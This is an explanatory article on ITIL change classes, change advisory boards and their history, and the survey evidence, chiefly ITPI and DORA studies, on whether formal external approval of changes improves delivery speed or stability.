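# Change advisory boards, ITIL change classes and the evidence on formal change approval

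## How ITIL classifies changes and who approves them

Change management in information technology is the practice of deciding which changes to a running service may go ahead, when, and on whose authority. A new version of a program, a different network setting or a replacement router can each stop a service that customers depend on. But leaving a service unchanged eventually causes problems too, because users' needs and attackers' methods change. Someone therefore has to approve or reject each change, and organisations disagree about who that should be.

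The most widely used guidance on approving changes is ITIL, a framework for running IT services. A British government body, the Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency (CCTA), started it in the 1980s, and PeopleCert, an examinations company, has owned it since 2021, according to Celonis' *What is ITIL change management and how should you approach it?* ITIL sorts changes into three classes (standard, normal and emergency), each with its own approval process. Riskier changes have traditionally gone to a change advisory board (CAB), a committee with members from several parts of the organisation. Supporters of the board think independent review catches mistakes. Critics would leave the decision with the team that wrote the change, and a third group would choose who decides based on the risk of each change. All three groups use ITIL's terms, and they disagree partly about what ITIL recommends,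 which has changed between editions.

### What counts as a change

IT Process Maps' *Change Management*, a template vendor's summary of ITIL version 3, defines a change as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect IT services, including processes, documents and supplier interfaces as well as equipment. ITIL 4 broadened this to anything with a "direct or indirect effect on services", as quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*. Under this definition, correcting a spelling mistake on a checkout page and moving to another data centre are both changes. No organisation could give both the same scrutiny, so how it sorts changes matters a great deal.

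Most of the debate over approval concerns software, where changes follow their own process. An engineer edits a private copy of the code, then opens a pull request, a proposed set of edits that colleagues can read line by line before accepting or rejecting it. In peer review, another engineer, usually from the same team, examines and approves the edits. The author can then merge them into the team's shared code. A deployment pipeline, a chain of automated steps, then builds the program, tests it and installs it in production, the live system that customers use. Continuous integration means merging small edits often and testing each one automatically, and continuous delivery means keeping the merged code ready for release at any moment. Engineers call the two together CI/CD. If a release causes problems, the team can roll it back by reinstalling the previous version.

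Two newer developments have increased the number of changes that take this route. Under infrastructure as code, engineers describe servers and networks in text files, so a change to a server or network also arrives as a pull request. Coding agents, AI systems that plan and write software changes with little step-by-step human direction, can open pull requests as engineers do.

An organisation can approve a change when the code is merged, when it is deployed, or at both points. If it treats acceptance of the pull request as the ITIL authorisation, each change needs only one decision. Also sending the merged code to a board adds a second decision, made by people who may never have read the code.

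### The three classes

A standard change is a low-risk, well-understood, documented change of a type approved in advance, so each instance needs no new approval. Atlassian's *Types of change management for ITSM teams*, a guide from a company that sells change-tracking software, gives the examples of adding memory or storage, replacing a failing router with an identical one, and creating a new instance of a database. A type of change usually becomes standard after being handled as a normal change for a while. Microsoft's *Change and Configuration SMF Overview*, part of the company's operations framework, sets a target of 80 per cent or more of operational changes being standard and presents this as a sign of maturity.

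An emergency change is one that must happen as soon as possible, for example to end an outage or close a security hole, and it follows a shortened procedure.

Everything else is a normal change, which somebody must assess, authorise and schedule individually. Atlassian's examples include both moving to a new data centre and making routine performance improvements, and it says a low-risk normal change may need only automated checks and peer review. Because the class is so wide, many organisations split it further into minor, significant and major changes.

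The three classes are defined by different criteria. A change is standard if it is low-risk and familiar, emergency if it is urgent, and normal otherwise. An emergency change may therefore be the riskiest of the week and still receive the least scrutiny beforehand. Atlassian defends this by arguing that a lengthy review would carry more risk than the quick fix. That argument holds for a real outage but is weaker for a change that became urgent because somebody forgot to plan it. Organisations differ on whether they allow such changes.

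### The change authority and the board

The change authority for a given type of change is whoever may approve it. This can be one manager, a committee or a whole team. *Change Enablement in ITIL 4*, an article on the trade site ITSM.tools, also lists peer review, automated approval inside a CI/CD pipeline and, for high-risk changes, business stakeholders. ITIL insists that each type of change have a change authority, but that authority does not have to be the board.

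The best-known body involved in approving changes is the change advisory board (CAB). According to IT Process Maps, its members usually come from all areas of the IT organisation, from the business and from outside parties such as suppliers. They help the change manager, who owns the whole process, to assess, rank and schedule changes. The board's name suggests that it only advises, but the firm's account is less clear. In its table of responsibilities, the change manager is accountable at every step and the board is only responsible for doing some of the work, yet in its description of the board's own step, the CAB authorises the planning of the change. At the University of Edinburgh, the board does decide on significant changes, which its members "Accept or Decline".

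Organisations also differ on which changes go to the change advisory board (CAB). Edinburgh lets a change coordinator approve minor changes, sends significant ones to the CAB and reserves major ones for senior management. In an example from IT Process Maps, major changes go to the full board and significant ones to the change manager, but later on the same page significant changes go to the board and only minor ones stay with the manager. "Changes that went to a CAB" may therefore cover different kinds of change at different companies, since a change that a manager can approve at one firm may have to go to a committee at another.

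Emergency changes go to a smaller body, the emergency change advisory board (ECAB), which is a core of CAB members who can respond at short notice. Its membership may depend on the emergency, since a failed database requires different people than a leaked password.

### One normal change, from request to review

Suppose a retailer wants to record the currency of every payment, but its payments database has no place to store it. The engineers must change the database's schema, which defines its tables and columns. This is a normal change because no pre-approved procedure covers it, it isn't an emergency, and it could break any program that reads the payments table.

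A change begins with a request for change, a form that describes the alteration, the reason for it, the proposed date and how to undo it. The change manager first checks the form and sends back requests that are incomplete or plainly impractical. An accepted request becomes the basis of a change record, which documents the change until it is closed.

The next step is to assess risk and impact, which some organisations have partly automated. At VCU Technology Services, the IT department of Virginia Commonwealth University, the requester fills in a risk and impact assessment for every change, and the change management system assigns the level from the answers. This method is quick and consistent, but its accuracy depends on how candid and knowledgeable the requester is. The retailer's answers should raise the level because the service handles money, several programs share the table, and the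 change becomes harder to reverse as customers keep making payments in the new format after the switch.

A change's level determines who approves it. In a traditional organisation, the schema change goes to the CAB, so it has to wait for a meeting. The University of Ottawa's *Information Technology (IT) Change Management* (2022) proposed two half-hour meetings a week, on Tuesday morning and Thursday afternoon. A request that missed Thursday's meeting would wait until Tuesday, and the CAB would have one hour a week to consider all normal changes.

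In IT Process Maps' account of ITIL's third version, a change needs more than one authorisation. The board first authorises planning. Once a detailed plan exists, a second authorisation allows building to start. A third, just before deployment, depends on whether all the components exist and the builders have tested them properly. Certain major changes also require a formal evaluation report before authorisation. This sequence suits a project in which building is expensive and planning comes first. It fits awkwardly with a team that works through pull requests, because the code, and often its test results, exist before anybody asks for permission, which leaves only the deployment decision to make.

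Once a change is approved, the change manager enters it in the change schedule, a calendar of approved changes that helps teams avoid conflicts. If the network team plans to replace equipment on Saturday night, for example, the payments team should schedule its change for another night. Otherwise, if a fault appears on Sunday, it will be hard to tell which change caused it. If the work will interrupt the service beyond what the organisation has promised its customers, the organisation warns them in a separate document called the projected service outage.

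The change is then deployed and reviewed. At VCU, the change manager closes the record only after the requester has validated the result and documented whether the change succeeded. According to IT Process Maps, the post-implementation review aims to ensure a complete history for later reference and to draw lessons from any mistakes. *Change Enablement*, a practice page from Metro State, a university in Minnesota, lists six steps for the whole process: record, assess, authorise, schedule, implement and review. It also says that the depth of assessment should be in proportion to the risk.

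### The two shorter routes

Renewing a website's certificate is an example of a standard change. A certificate is a small file that proves the site's identity to a browser, and it expires on a known date. Renewal is routine and documented, and mistakes are visible immediately. The procedure was assessed when it was added to the list of standard changes, so an engineer or a scheduled program can carry out each renewal without further assessment or authorisation. A change record is usually still required. The University of Central Florida's *Change Management Policy Procedure* (2017) requires one before a standard change is installed, and investigators can consult the record if the site later fails. Metro State often treats standard changes as service requests, the same channel staff might use to ask for a new laptop.

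An emergency change, such as rolling back a faulty release during an outage, still needs authorisation, but nearly all the other steps are shortened or postponed. The engineers already know they want to restore the previous version, so they phone an authority who is on duty, get approval and make the change. Metro State leaves both the documentation and the full review until afterwards. St George's, University of London's *IS Change Management Process* (2022) is stricter, letting the requester bypass the weekly CAB only after completing the request form, obtaining a director's approval and finishing the tests. UCF links every emergency change to an incident record so that the board can later see the outage that justified it.

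| Change | Class | Who approves | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a website certificate by a documented procedure | Standard | The authority that accepted this type of change; nobody for the individual renewal | Once, in advance |
| Altering the schema of a payments database | Normal, probably significant or major | The CAB, a senior manager or another authority that the policy names | Before deployment, for this change alone |
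| Rolling back a faulty release during an outage | Emergency | The ECAB, or a director on duty | Immediately before the rollback, with a full review afterwards |

A change's class depends on how well the organisation knows the procedure and how urgently it needs the result, so the changes in the table could be classed differently in other circumstances. The first renewal with a new certificate supplier is a normal change because nobody has yet tried the procedure. Replacing a certificate that has already expired and taken the shop offline is an emergency change. A team that rehearses rollbacks regularly could ask to have them added to the standard list, so that nobody would need to find a director at three in the morning to approve one. Database work is not always a normal change, as Atlassian's examples of standard changes include creating a new database.

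This flexibility invites misuse, most obviously of the emergency route. St George's list of typical emergency changes includes an enhancement to a service "where the CAB deadline was missed". But the University of Ottawa warns that lack of planning should not be an excuse for making changes urgent, and its two weekly meetings were meant to reduce the temptation to do so. Metro State treats a high percentage of emergency changes as a sign that the practice is failing. When the normal route is slow, people probably use the emergency route more often to avoid the wait.

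### From urgent changes to change enablement

CCTA's first book on the subject was *Change Management* (1989), a 54-page volume in the original ITIL library. The classes took their present shape over later editions. The second version called emergency changes "urgent", as IT Process Maps' *Change Management* page for that version shows. An Emergency Committee approved or rejected these changes when there was no time to convene the CAB properly. The change manager called the committee together, its membership varied with the situation, and its members had to agree on rules for availability and stand-ins. Standard changes also existed, but outside the process. Each organisation drew up rules for which changes could go ahead without change management.

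The second version therefore already had three routes and assigned each request to the change manager, the CAB or the Emergency Committee according to its category, but it did not present the routes as a single set of three change types. That set was in place by the third version, which MKC Training's *ITIL 4's Move from Change Management to Change Enablement* dates to 2007, with a refresh in 2011. "Urgent" changes were renamed "emergency" changes, the committee became the ECAB, and the standard change became one of the three types. Universities soon worked this way. A 2010 procedure from Stanford University, for example, has separate sections for emergency changes, standard pre-approved changes, and minor, significant and major changes.

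ITIL 4 renamed the practice twice. The Foundation book, published in 2019, called it "change control", but practitioners disliked the term, and by 2020 the full practice guide was titled "change enablement". AXELOS, then the publisher, concluded in *Continuous Integration/Continuous Deployment (Of Guidance)* that it needed to look at who reviewed its drafts and find more reviewers from different backgrounds. Karu (2023), a member of the team that revised the practice guides, attributes the new name to the pace of the work. He argues that IT changes that once took weeks or months now take hours or seconds, so organisations need a practice that helps changes along more than it holds them back. The amended syllabus also removed "IT" from the definition of a change, according to a notice at Reference Global for a revised study guide.

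MKC Training, a firm that teaches the ITIL courses, says ITIL 4 replaced the CAB model of earlier versions with the change authority and "delegated authority", which allows peer reviewers and automation to approve changes. The terms used in the official courses support this. Fast Lane's *ITIL 4 Practitioner* outline lists the key terms of the practice as change, change model (a repeatable procedure for one kind of change), standard change, emergency change and change authority. O'Reilly's *Value Streams for New Services*, a chapter from an ITIL 4 guide, lists the roles as change manager, change coordinator and change authority, and neither list includes the CAB.

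Metro State, which follows ITIL 4, keeps a CAB for expert advice on high-impact changes and encourages decentralised authorisation for the rest, so it is too strong to say that ITIL 4 replaced the board. The third version of ITIL also relied on boards less than its reputation suggests. According to IT Process Maps' summary, it advised organisations to name a change authority for each type of change, decentralise approval of standard changes, and keep the full process for a small number of significant ones. That page has been updated since ITIL 4 appeared, so some of its emphasis may reflect the newer guidance, but ITSM.tools also calls it a misconception that the third version sent every change to the board. ITIL 4 made a narrower but still large change by allowing a colleague who reads the pull request, or a rule in the pipeline, to be the authority for a normal change. Current ITIL does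 not require an organisation to send every change to a weekly committee.

### What Version 5 retains

PeopleCert announced ITIL (Version 5) in January 2026. It keeps all 34 ITIL 4 management practices, including change enablement, under the same names, according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Changes Explained*. The purpose of change enablement is also almost word for word the same as in ITIL 4. The new Foundation book's glossary, reproduced in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*, describes it as maximising the number of successful changes by ensuring that people assess risks properly, authorising changes to proceed and managing a change schedule.

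PeopleCert, ITIL's publisher, has so far said little about the three change classes in ITIL Version 5. *ITIL Foundation (Version 5), what's new?*, by two of its ITIL architects, Jouravlev and Griffith, presents the edition as an evolution of ITIL 4. The Foundation level defines practices such as change management, while the practice guides contain the full guidance. PeopleCert scheduled the new guides for the second half of 2026. Its February 2026 Foundation syllabus, reprinted in Bordewijk's *ITIL® 5 Foundation Courseware* (2026), requires candidates to define "change", continuous integration, continuous delivery and continuous deployment. The syllabus does not mention the standard, normal and emergency types or the CAB.

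*Change Enablement*, a page on the anonymous study site ITIL v5 Compass, states that all three change classes and the change authority continue in Version 5. This is likely, since the publisher describes the new version as an evolution, but the site is not official. It also recommends a regular CAB meeting, which suggests that its author drew on general practice as well as the new text. It is established that Version 5 keeps the practice and its purpose, and that PeopleCert has not announced the withdrawal of ITIL 4's classes.

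Version 5 also gives AI a larger role, though the early writing on change is more about preparing changes than approving them. *ITIL 5, AI, and the New Shape of Change Enablement* (Alstrom, 2026), a member's post on PeopleCert's community site, describes a hypothetical small IT team whose AI assistant prompts the team about risks, generates a rollback checklist and drafts the message to users. The team fills in the details and makes the change itself.

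### The military forerunners

American military procurement matched the level of approval to the weight of a change before ITIL did, under the name of configuration control. The US Department of Defense's *Configuration Control* (1978), also known as DOD-STD-480A, predates CCTA's book by eleven years. A contractor who saw the need for an engineering change first classified it as Class I or Class II, then submitted a formal proposal to the Government. Officials either approved or disapproved the change, or merely concurred or declined to concur in the contractor's classification. This suggests that they decided whether to allow major changes but, for minor ones, checked only that the contractor had classified them correctly.

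The same passage describes something close to a standard change. Once equipment had passed its qualification or first-article test, a contractor could make certain part substitutions already authorised by military specifications without opening a Class I or Class II change. Specified characteristics of the equipment had to stay the same, and the contractor had to keep a list of every substitution for the life of the contract. Four decades later, UCF similarly gave its IT staff advance permission for known types of change and required them to record each instance.

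The "A" in the standard's number marks it as a revision of an earlier text. The US Department of Defense published the next revision, *MIL-STD-480B*, in 1988, the year before CCTA's book, and superseded it with *MIL-STD-973* in 1992. The department's later handbook, *MIL-HDBK-61A*, requires a properly constituted Government Configuration Control Board to approve or disapprove every Class I proposal. This board clearly resembles a CAB, but the handbook describes the mature arrangement and is too late to prove on its own that such boards came before ITIL's.

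The evidence that the military had an emergency class before ITIL did is even weaker. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-3046(AR)* sorts engineering changes by priority into routine, urgent and emergency, much as ITIL does, but the text is a draft from after the 480 series, so it doesn't show which came first.

The two vocabularies have since moved closer together. The 2019 update to the US Air Force's process document *Change Control* (2014) notes that Class I and Class II had become "Major" and "Minor", in line with a new edition of the industry standard EIA-649. However, the dates establish only that the American standards came first. CCTA's writers may have known those standards, or they may have faced the same problem, a large and costly system that many people keep altering, and solved it in the same way.

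## The case for approval by a board

ITIL no longer requires a change advisory board (CAB), but many organisations keep one. The University of Notre Dame requires CAB approval for every major change (*Change Enablement*), and Queen Mary University of London's CAB meets weekly to consider significant and major requests (*Change Advisory Board*).

Forrester's *The New Change Management*, a research summary from a technology advisory firm, names coordination, risk reduction and an audit trail as legitimate purposes of a change process. Forrester thinks all three still matter to teams that release software continuously, though it found no benefit in sending every change to a board. Supporters of the board argue that people from several functions, meeting before a change goes live, can serve these purposes better than a colleague who reads the code.

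### Collisions between changes

Some failures come only from a combination of changes. Board members can spot these risks because they see everything planned for the week, while an engineer reviewing a pull request sees one change.

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example keeps the main copy of its payments database in one data centre and a standby in a second, ready to take over if the main copy stops. The database team plans to switch off the main copy for an hour on Saturday night to upgrade it, while the standby handles payments. The network team plans to replace the router that connects the second data centre the same night, which will cut that site off for an hour. Each plan is safe alone because the other data centre can still handle payments. If the two hours overlap, the main copy is off and nothing can reach the standby, so the retailer cannot take payments.

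| Possible approver | What the approver examines | Chance of noticing the clash |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague on the database team | The upgrade script and the switch to the standby | Low, since nothing in the script mentions the router |
| A colleague on the network team | The new router's settings | Low, since the settings don't show which databases depend on the router |
| An automated rule in the pipeline | Test results for one change at a time | None, since each test assumes that the other data centre is working |
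| The change manager | The change schedule | Good, if the manager knows that the standby sits behind that router |
| The board | Both requests, with managers from both teams present | Good, since the database manager only has to mention the standby |

A board can also include people without technical expertise who know when a change would disrupt the business, such as when a shop's biggest sale of the year starts at midnight on Saturday. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), in *IT Change Management, 3rd Edition*, recommends a CAB of business and IT leaders partly for this reason. It warns that leaving the wider organisation out of approval makes a change more likely to disrupt a critical business activity. A 4th edition (2026) has since replaced that guide.

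A shared calendar, such as the change schedule, also shows both jobs, which is an argument against needing a meeting. SLAC, a physics laboratory in California, has something similar but still holds a CAB meeting every Monday. Its *IT Change Management* page describes change requests that anyone with an account can read and a chat channel that carries news of them.

A large retailer may have thirty jobs on a Saturday night, and a calendar shows which of them overlap but not which depend on each other. Someone needs a record of those dependencies. Many organisations keep one in a configuration management database (CMDB), which tracks IT equipment and the relationships between its parts, as *Learning from Change* (2026) explains. ITChronicles' *Do We Still Need Change Advisory Board (CAB)?* argues that tools with conflict checkers and online approvals can probably replace the meeting. That seems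 right if the CMDB is accurate, but when it is out of date, the database manager may know the dependencies better.

Boards miss some collisions too. One team might cut the time that the checkout page waits for the payments service from ten seconds to three. If another team then adds a five-second fraud check to that service, perhaps months later, checkout will fail. A board would catch this only if somebody remembered the first change while discussing the second. An automated test that runs the current versions of both programs together is more likely to catch it.

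Even the board's best-known critics accept the coordination argument. DORA, the DevOps Research and Assessment programme at Google Cloud, associates outside approval with slower delivery, yet it gives the CAB a "vital role" in notifying and coordinating teams. It also wants the board to help teams improve their processes and to advise on business decisions, such as whether to release early and accept more risk. The remaining dispute is whether a coordinating board also needs the power to stop a change. In the retailer's case it probably doesn't, because a network manager who hears about the database upgrade will move the router work without an order, but a veto matters when neither team will give way.

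### Knowledge and independence

The risk-reduction argument makes two claims about board members: they know things the author doesn't, and they have no stake in the author's deadline.

Notre Dame's board includes managers from across the IT department so that each can contribute expertise. For instance, a security manager may know that attackers are already exploiting the component an engineer wants to install. But DORA warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. Most board members would make little of a line in a script that locks the payments table for twenty minutes. Kevin Holland, a consultant quoted by the software vendor InvGate, blames ITIL's second version for overcrowded boards, because it called for "decision irrelevant" people such as the capacity manager to attend.

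Queen Mary's board takes technical advice from experts who understand the proposed change. These experts are typically managers or team leaders from the area concerned, or outside contractors hired to do the work, so they are often the people who most want the change to go ahead. Relying on their advice makes the board better informed but less independent.

The independence claim is still serious. An engineer who has promised a feature by Friday has a reason to read an ambiguous test result generously, and a colleague on the same team has probably made the same promise. A manager from another department is free of that deadline, but so is an engineer from another team, who could also read the code, so independence alone doesn't require a committee. Independence also has a drawback that supporters of boards tend to overlook, because a board member who would take the blame for an outage, but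 not for a late feature, has a reason to be too cautious.

Written rules can also keep a change from being rushed. *A Consensus of Thought in Applying Change Management to Information System Environments* recounts a configuration error at Goldman Sachs that turned contingent options orders into live orders priced at $1. The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in 2015 that the bank's policies on software changes had not required several precautions that would probably have prevented the incident, and Goldman paid a $7 million penalty. This is good evidence for compulsory precautions but weaker evidence for a board, since a deployment pipeline can also block a change until the required steps are complete.

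### A record of who accepted the risk

A board can record that someone with authority over a service, such as payments, agreed to put it at risk at a particular time. A merged pull request shows only that a colleague approved the code. The *Infrastructure Security Office (ISO) Change Management Process* at SUNY Fredonia, a public university in New York State, requires the CAB to approve changes by consensus, forbids anonymous votes and requires the result of each discussion to be posted online. After a failure, investigators can find out who agreed to the change and what concerns they had heard.

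ITSM.tools' *Beyond the CAB* takes the opposite view, that most boards diffuse accountability, and proposes that named individuals review each change in their own time instead. When a dozen people consent, each can reasonably say that the others made the decision. Fredonia's consensus rule is more open to this criticism than Notre Dame's arrangement, in which a named chair makes the final decision.

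Keeping an audit trail does not require a meeting either. Forrester considers the audit trails in modern delivery tools far more rigorous than any manual process, and its *Ringing Down The Curtain On Change Management Theater* adds that chat logs preserve both a change and the reasoning behind it. A tool can prompt the head of payments to accept a risk by name, just as a chairman can. Of the three purposes, the audit trail is the weakest argument for a committee, provided the organisation decides in advance whose name it needs.

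### Preparing to face questions

A board might improve changes without rejecting any. Brigham Young University's *Change Management* page tells staff that its CAB most often rejects changes because fields are incomplete or vague, and that their plans for checking and reversing a change must be specific, measurable and realistic. An engineer who expects to explain on Monday how to undo a database change has a reason to work it out on Friday. She may find that undoing it would lose a day's payments and postpone the change herself, in which case the minutes of Monday's meeting would not record the board's effect.

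If boards deter poorly prepared changes, they are hard to judge from their own records. A board may reject few changes because it approves them without scrutiny or because everyone prepares carefully for it, so neither supporters nor the critics who sometimes cite a low rejection rate as proof of a rubber stamp can rely on that figure. A fair test would compare the failure rates of similar changes whose authors did and did not have to face a board.

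A simpler objection is that the benefit comes from expecting hard questions, whoever asks them. A colleague who knows the database may ask harder ones than a committee with thirty requests to review. And if boards most often reject requests for vague answers on the form, engineers may mainly learn to fill in the form well.

Boards can also deter people from bypassing the process. Fredonia's CAB sends an email after a first violation, requires retraining after a second and removes the person's access after a third. The older research on change control covers this kind of deterrence more than it covers careful preparation.

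### Visible Ops and the IT Process Institute

Much of that research came from the IT Process Institute (ITPI), a small firm in Eugene, Oregon. Its co-founder Gene Kim was also chief technology officer of Tripwire, which sold software for detecting changes to computer systems. Kim later co-wrote *Accelerate* (2018), which set out DORA's early findings, so he contributed to the best-known evidence both for and against board approval.

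In *Auditable Security Controls Of Best In Class Security and IT Operations Organizations* (2004), Kim lists objections to change management that he had heard at 30 round tables with practitioners, including that it slows work down. He replies that the best IT departments were also the strictest about change.

ITPI's *The Visible Ops Handbook* drew on more than three years of studying high-performing organisations. It claims that organisations cause almost 80 per cent of their outages themselves, so its four phases begin with controlling risky changes. In the later phases, organisations find fragile systems, create reproducible standard builds and use measurements to keep improving. According to a reader's notes on the book, *Ok, we all love DevOps. But now what?*, more than 99 per cent of the high performers' changes succeeded, and they spent under 5 per cent of their time on unplanned work,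 against a typical 40 per cent.

According to the same notes, the handbook recommends weekly change management meetings and sends urgent changes to a CAB during a temporary freeze, while aiming for as many changes as possible with as little bureaucracy as possible. But the researchers started from organisations that were already doing well. Struggling organisations may have held weekly meetings too, so the meetings may not explain the successful ones' results.

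The handbook's best-known advice is to "electrify the fence". Fortra, which now owns Tripwire, describes the method in its white paper *Tripwire and Visible Ops*. Managers first restrict changes to agreed hours. Software then detects what has changed on each system, staff match every change to an approved request, and managers investigate any change without one. Fortra says people are much less likely to bypass the process when they know about the monitoring, but it gives no figure for the effect, and it sells the monitoring software.

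ITPI's surveys had a broader base than the handbook. Its *IT Controls Performance Study* compared 98 organisations' use of 63 controls from COBIT, a framework for governing IT, with 25 measures of performance. Researchers from three American universities helped to analyse the answers. Organisations that used the 21 most influential controls had a change success rate 12 to 26 per cent higher and 12 to 37 per cent less unplanned work. The trade magazine *Baseline* reported that Kim had contributed to the study's early development.

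In SC Media's *Go from 'visibly victimized' to 'silently competent'*, Kim described the results of ITPI's 2006 benchmark, which also covered 63 COBIT controls. Every high performer, and no medium or low performer, had two controls, neither of them a board: monitoring for unauthorised changes, and defined consequences for people who made them on purpose. The security company Tenable interprets both as deterrents. Such a clean split is rare in survey data, and it deserves some caution because Kim worked for a company that sold one of the two controls.

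The largest of these studies weakens the case for relying on oversight alone. ITPI surveyed 341 organisations about 57 practices and 15 performance measures, and announced the results in *IT Process Institute study shows specific change, configuration and release practices* (2007). It grouped the most common practices into twelve sets, of which seven predicted top performance and five had no statistically significant effect. Rigorous building, testing and rollback of releases had the broadest benefits, which ITPI's *Change Configuration and Release Performance Study* summarises as "Release trumps change". Tracking and overseeing changes was "necessary, but not sufficient". "Necessary" is a strong word here, because a survey can show that good performers oversee their changes but not that they would do worse if they stopped. Tripwire was one of the study's four sponsors.

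In 2007, only 19 per cent of respondents had a CMDB in broad use, so few organisations had the record of systems and dependencies that an automatic conflict checker needs, and a meeting may have been the best substitute. Clear separation of duties, together with defined roles and restricted access to production, also predicted better performance that year. This finding is the strongest support for a board, because it favours putting somebody between the person who writes a change and the live system. In Visible Ops, however, separation means that developers cannot change production themselves, and a deployment pipeline can enforce that without a committee.

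Together, the ITPI studies make a reasonable case for knowing about every change, testing it and being able to reverse it, although the studies have commercial ties. A team can do all of that without a board, and the studies' published findings do not compare organisations with and without boards.

Accounts of single organisations have the same gap. *Change Management* (Andrade, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2016) describes a large Brazilian government company where uncontrolled changes had caused outages, mostly in business hours, and nobody could trace what had changed. The company introduced a request form, a risk team to assess and categorise requests, and a form to complete after each change. In the first half of 2015 it recorded 200 requests, of which 17 (8.5 per cent) failed, meaning that they missed their time window or their goal. The paper gives no failure rate from before the new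 process, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Supervisors and managers of the affected teams approved the changes, with no board involved. The main benefit employees noticed was better communication, as users now heard about interruptions before they happened.

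## The case against outside approval: the DORA findings

Gene Kim later studied outside approval directly. In late 2013 he joined Nicole Forsgren, a researcher in management information systems, and Jez Humble, a software consultant, to run an annual survey with Puppet, which sells software for automating IT operations. Their work became the DORA programme. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports the first four years of results, based on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. It found that teams that needed outside approval delivered software more slowly and had no fewer failed changes. Critics of boards still rely heavily on this finding.

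### Four measures of delivery

DORA judges delivery by two measures of speed and two of stability. Deployment frequency is how often the organisation releases code to production. Lead time is how long a change takes to go from commit, when an engineer adds finished code to the project's records, to running in production. Restore time is how long it usually takes to get a service working again after an incident. The 2019 survey defined change failure rate as the percentage of changes that degrade the service and then need a remedy, such as a rollback or a patch. *Accelerate* counts a change as failed if it degrades the service or needs a remedy.

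Respondents answer for the main application they work on, and they choose from bands such as "between one week and one month". DORA relies on these estimates and does not collect system records. A clustering algorithm then groups respondents whose answers to the four questions are similar, without knowing which answers are good. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) found four groups, with these median answers:

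| Measure | Elite (20%) | High (23%) | Medium (44%) | Low (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment frequency | Several times a day | Between daily and weekly | Between weekly and monthly | Between monthly and six-monthly |
| Lead time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months |
| Restore time | Under an hour | Under a day | Under a day | A week to a month |
| Change failure rate | 0–15% | 0–15% | 0–15% | 46–60% |

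DORA concludes from such tables that speed and stability go together. This contradicts the usual reason for having a board, which is that a slower process is safer.

Deployment frequency is also a proxy for batch size, the amount of change in one release, which is hard to measure directly in software. If a team writes the same amount of code but releases less often, each release contains more code.

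### From answers to findings

Nobody has a list of everyone who works in software delivery, so DORA uses snowball sampling. It invites people through mailing lists and social media and asks them to pass the survey on. Almost 1,000 people answered in 2019. About half were in North America, 38 per cent worked in the technology industry, and 26 per cent had jobs in DevOps or the related field of site reliability. (DevOps is a movement that brings developers and operations staff together and favours frequent, automated releases.) DORA concedes that its sample probably covers only organisations that already know about DevOps. It also quotes a 3 per cent margin of error, but that margin accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and a snowball sample isn't random.

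Some things DORA studies, such as trust or a heavyweight approval process, have no natural unit. For these, the researchers write several statements and ask respondents how strongly they agree with each. They check that answers to the statements rise and fall together, which suggests the statements describe one thing, and that these answers don't simply track answers about something else. A set of statements that passes both checks becomes a construct, and each respondent gets a score on it.

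The researchers then estimate how well the score on one construct predicts the score on another. The 2019 model does this for many constructs together, using a form of regression called partial least squares. Each survey measured everything at one point in time, so it can show that heavy approval and slow delivery occur together, but not which came first. The data therefore don't justify interpreting the arrows DORA draws between constructs as "drives" or "impacts", as DORA invites readers to do. Forsgren and colleagues acknowledge that they did no causal analysis because they lacked the data for it.

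### The results up to 2018

The finding on approval first appeared in Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), which had more than 9,200 responses. IT performance was lower where an external body had to approve deployments and higher where the technical team relied on peer review. External approval had no effect on restore times and a negligible effect on failed changes. Humble's summary on his Continuous Delivery blog, *the 2014 state of devops report is here* (2014), contrasts external approval with peer review of code. The claim is therefore that a board adds almost no stability beyond what peer review provides, not that review is useless.

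In *Accelerate*, Forsgren and colleagues found that approval by an external body, such as a manager or a CAB, was correlated with longer lead times, less frequent deployment and slower restoration, but not with change failure rate. They call such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". They recommend review within the team or pair programming, in which two engineers write the code together, along with a deployment pipeline that rejects bad changes. They recommend the same process for infrastructure and database changes.

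The two accounts agree on speed and failed changes but differ on restore time. The 2014 account reports no effect, while the book reports worse restore times with outside approval. A board could plausibly slow recovery if it has to approve the fix, but most boards let emergency changes skip the queue, so the link to slower recovery is the least certain of the findings.

The book's comparison came from a question with four possible answers. Summaries of the book usually list them as external approval for all production changes, approval only for high-risk changes (to a database, for example), peer review, and no approval process. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better than others, and teams that needed external approval for every change performed worse. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no correlation with performance.

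That last result bears on every policy that sorts changes by risk, including ITIL's. Supporters of such policies can say it shows that checking only the dangerous changes avoids the loss of speed, while critics can point out that the checks brought no visible benefit. The result can't settle the matter, partly because the option doesn't specify whether a colleague or a committee approved the changes. The 2014 performance score combined deployment frequency, lead time and restore time, and left out change failure rate because it did not move with the other three. If the high-risk result uses the same score, it cannot show whether those approvals prevented failures.

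Elsewhere in the book, Forsgren and colleagues list having a CAB among the factors that did not predict performance, yet they also say that boards are negatively correlated with tempo and stability. Both statements can be true if some boards only coordinate, since an organisation that holds a weekly meeting to compare schedules has a CAB but doesn't make its engineers wait for permission. "Stability" would then have to mean restore time, since failure rate showed no correlation.

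### The 2019 survey

In 2019 DORA measured approval with two new constructs. The first was a formal process, in which an external body such as a CAB or a senior manager must approve significant changes. The second was a clearly understood process, in which team members know every step from "submitted" to "accepted" for their usual changes and feel confident of getting timely approval.

Respondents whose organisations had the formal process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. DORA doesn't report how many respondents had each kind of process or give a margin of error for either ratio. Low performers made up 12 per cent of the sample, or about 120 people. The rate of low performers among respondents without formal approval can't have been above that average, so the rate among those with it can't have been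 above about 31 per cent (2.6 times 12). At least two thirds of respondents with formal approval were therefore in the medium group or better.

The statistical link between approvals and delivery performance was also weaker than most in the model. DORA reports that chance alone would produce a link that strong less than one time in 20, compared with one in 1,000 for most of the other links.

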